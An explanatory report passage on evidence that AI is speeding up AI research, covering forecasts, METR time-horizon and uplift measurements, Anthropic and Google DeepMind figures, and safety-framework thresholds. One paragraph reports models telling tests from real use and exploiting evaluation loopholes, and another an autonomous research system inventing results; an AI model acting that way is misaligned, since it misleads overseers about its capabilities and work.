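Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who both worked at Epoch AI and helped write the report, co-wrote the study behind most of the λ/β estimates above. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, both Forethought papers draw heavily on that study. Besiroglu is less persuaded by the idea of an explosion. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", because so much besides raw power had to change. Experts can therefore start from the same estimates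 and expect quite different outcomes, depending on how much weight they give to factors the model leaves out.

Bengio and Hinton are closer to the view that automated research would sharply speed up progress. In their 2024 paper, they argued that progress in AI enables faster progress, since companies use AI to automate programming, data collection and chip design. In 2023, Hinton said that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 years or less.

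### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The most aggressive recent forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote for the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* described AI automating its own development in 2027. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

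In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

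The biggest reason for the November revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The forecasters took this to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

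| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating AI's research taste, or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the research gain per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Using only runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |

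The agreement among these dates is less reassuring than it looks. The last method takes METR's estimate as given, and the research-taste forecast also depends on the recent pace of progress. The full model gives later dates if the forecasters also set the AI-driven speed-up in May at only 1.2-fold. They published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and reached no firm conclusion about why their earlier model had gone wrong.

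METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI still accounted for 80% of the gain at the low end, AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Outsiders can't easily narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, uses it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) to calculate that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The ratio λ/β was meant to show whether it will compound, but a single measurement of the current speed can't determine that ratio. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that existing claims rest on weak data and badly specified models, and that targeted experiments would do more to settle the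 matter. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how they divide R&D spending between staff, data and compute, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI researchers.

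## What the report's later updates and AI companies' own measurements show

A full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* comes out about once a year, which Bengio thought too slow for the field, so his team began publishing Key Updates, short reports on whatever had changed most since the last edition. The first came out in October 2025 and covered capabilities. Several of its findings are relevant to whether AI was speeding up AI progress, though the update doesn't discuss that question.

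### The first Key Update

Models had become much better at programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, the best score rose from about 41% in late 2024 to over 60% less than a year later. Some of that gain may come from models having memorized the problems. One analysis cited in the update found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between what models wrote and the benchmark's problems, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other tests. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly for this reason, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

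The update's example of AI that improves algorithms is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic test selects the better versions. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it said the system had made one routine used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. The overall gain was small because the routine was only a small part of the training.

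The writers also thought mathematical reasoning was worth monitoring, partly because it contributes to AI research. Several models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July.

Even so, the update describes AI as a complement to human researchers rather than a replacement. It cites an evaluation of an autonomous research system whose papers had shallow literature reviews, many failed experiments and occasionally invented results. It also cites a finding that AI-generated research ideas scored lower on quality than human ideas that went on to be published. That comparison favors humans, because most human ideas are never published.

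### From two hours to a working week

The update also reported that the time horizon of the best models had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates this. METR estimates how long a skilled human takes to do each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by paying people to do them. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the task's length, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

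A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent with that horizon can't do everything a person could do in two hours. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of newcomers to the project, and someone who already knew the code would probably be quicker.

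By May 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon, but the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

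The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on those. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is METR's own research work, so this result is better evidence about automating research than a result from another long programming task would be.

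David Owen, who ran the 2024 interviews with AI researchers, has since found a similar weakness. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These early results rest on a single human method, so another target might have given a quite different percentage.

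Horizons also look shorter on the companies' internal work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google had published on that work with the horizons predicted from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The predictions are extrapolations, and the internal tasks differ from METR's, so the exact ratios don't mean much. But a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that a model with a week-long horizon can do a week of a researcher's job.

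### The second Key Update and the 2026 edition

The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Many AI companies manage risk through a safety framework, a document that describes what the company will do as its models become more capable. A framework can include thresholds, such as one for how much AI has sped up the company's own research. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to the second full edition of the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such commitments were still voluntary.

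The new edition, published in February 2026, gave AI R&D automation more prominence. The January 2025 executive summary did not mention the subject. The 2026 summary said that progress by 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically", for instance if AI systems "begin to speed up AI research itself". The first edition had also included slow, steady and fast trajectories, but the new edition used automated research as its example of what could cause the fast one.

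The word "begin" is odd, because the first edition had already described developers as increasingly using AI to accelerate their research. Perhaps it refers to a speed-up large enough to change the overall pace. METR's later work suggests that progress at Anthropic had been faster since October 2025, four months before the new edition appeared, although METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed at that stage.

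Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could now reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. This is shorter than the Key Update's two hours because "reliably" is a stricter standard than succeeding half the time. Models still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer tasks, which is a serious limitation in research. They had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations. A company that tests whether its models can automate research might therefore get the wrong answer.

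The group of writers had also changed, and now included both Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the estimates of a software intelligence explosion, and the sceptic Sayash Kapoor.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Two companies have since published detailed figures about their own research. These look contradictory unless one separates the share of work AI does from the research speed-up and the progress speed-up.

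| Company and date | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions | Share of work |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Claude led 26% of AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February | Share of work |
| Anthropic, 2026 staff survey | About 4 times as productive | Research speed-up, as staff judged it |
| Anthropic, since October 2025 | Capability index rising 1.9 times as fast as before | Progress speed-up |
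| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | About 88% of code changes needed a human | Share of work |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Capability index rising at a steady rate | Progress speed-up |

Anthropic gave the 90% figure in a securities filing, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). It also said in the filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's research goes 45 times as fast, because writing code now takes so little effort that engineers can write it for things they would once have skipped.

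According to a comment on an analysis by METR's Kwa, engineers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code output, even if coding became instant, as long as each piece of code still needed the same amount of other work. A much larger rise means that the extra code either replaces some of that other work or is worth less than the code people used to write.

The 26% figure is more informative because it covers R&D work in general. Anthropic described it in a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic's own models rated pieces of work by how much Claude had contributed, and "led" means that Claude took the lead under human supervision. If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with anything else, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The speed-up could be higher, since Claude also helps with the other 74%, or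 lower, since people have to check its work. The models may also have overrated Claude's contribution because they were rating work by their own model family. Overrating is less likely to explain the rise from under 1% in six months, if Anthropic rated the work the same way throughout.

Staff surveys measure the research speed-up more directly but not very well. The news site Tokenfeed reported that Anthropic surveyed 130 employees, who estimated a fourfold gain, and that the company believed the real gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that the risk from automated R&D was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

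Anthropic has also tested research judgement by checking whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions as well as the human researcher. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. METR's experience with AI-designed evaluations is a reason for caution about these results. Choosing the next step in a project that somebody else has set up is easier than deciding what the project should be.

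### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

The progress figure comes from METR, an outside organization whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

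Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

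According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative to AI. The claim that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is much harder to assess, because METR had to leave out most of the evidence behind its conclusions.

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra works this out in steps:

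- Compute still grows at its old rate, so algorithmic efficiency has to grow two to three times as fast to double progress overall.
- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. Getting two to three times the output from the same compute then takes four to nine times the labour.
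- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which seems to fit. But the second step assumes that labour can partly make up for a shortage of compute, and Whitfill and Wu's data don't settle whether it can. If it can't, no amount of extra labour would have doubled progress, and METR's result would need another explanation.

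METR has started to measure the research speed-up by experiment. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This compares two generations of AI, so the speed-up over working without AI could be much larger. The study was a pilot with a single task that a computer can score.

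Full automation of AI R&D still seems some way off. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results a computer can check. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI R&D, but was uncertain.

### Why Google DeepMind reports something different

In October 2026 Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name. The report added that AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

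Google's 88% and Anthropic's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's figure is the share of code that AI wrote, while Google's is the share of changes that a human had to steer or contribute to. A programmer can steer a change without writing any of its code, and AI also wrote most of Google's production code. The 12% of Google's changes that needed no human are more comparable to the 26% of Anthropic's R&D work that Claude led. By that rough comparison, AI works more independently at Anthropic, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 12% and 90%.

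The difference in progress is harder to explain. It may be partly real, since the companies have different models and their staff may use them differently. It may also be partly due to how progress was measured. Each company has its own index and baseline, and METR's lowest estimate for Anthropic, 1.1, would be hard to tell from a steady trend. Google also assessed itself, whereas METR made the estimate for Anthropic.

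A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI now supplies much of the extra research effort needed to keep progress steady, without making the trend steeper. More frequent releases don't show a steeper trend, because each release could be a smaller improvement.

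### Thresholds and proposals to slow down

These measurements matter most at Anthropic, because its safety framework contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D, with the automation of AI R&D as a plausible cause.

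Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate of a speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

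METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's data can't show which of them is right, because the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of the threshold of two. A threshold of exactly two is too precise for the available measurements, and it lets a company choose the reading that suits it.

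Anthropic has said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, according to The Decoder. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
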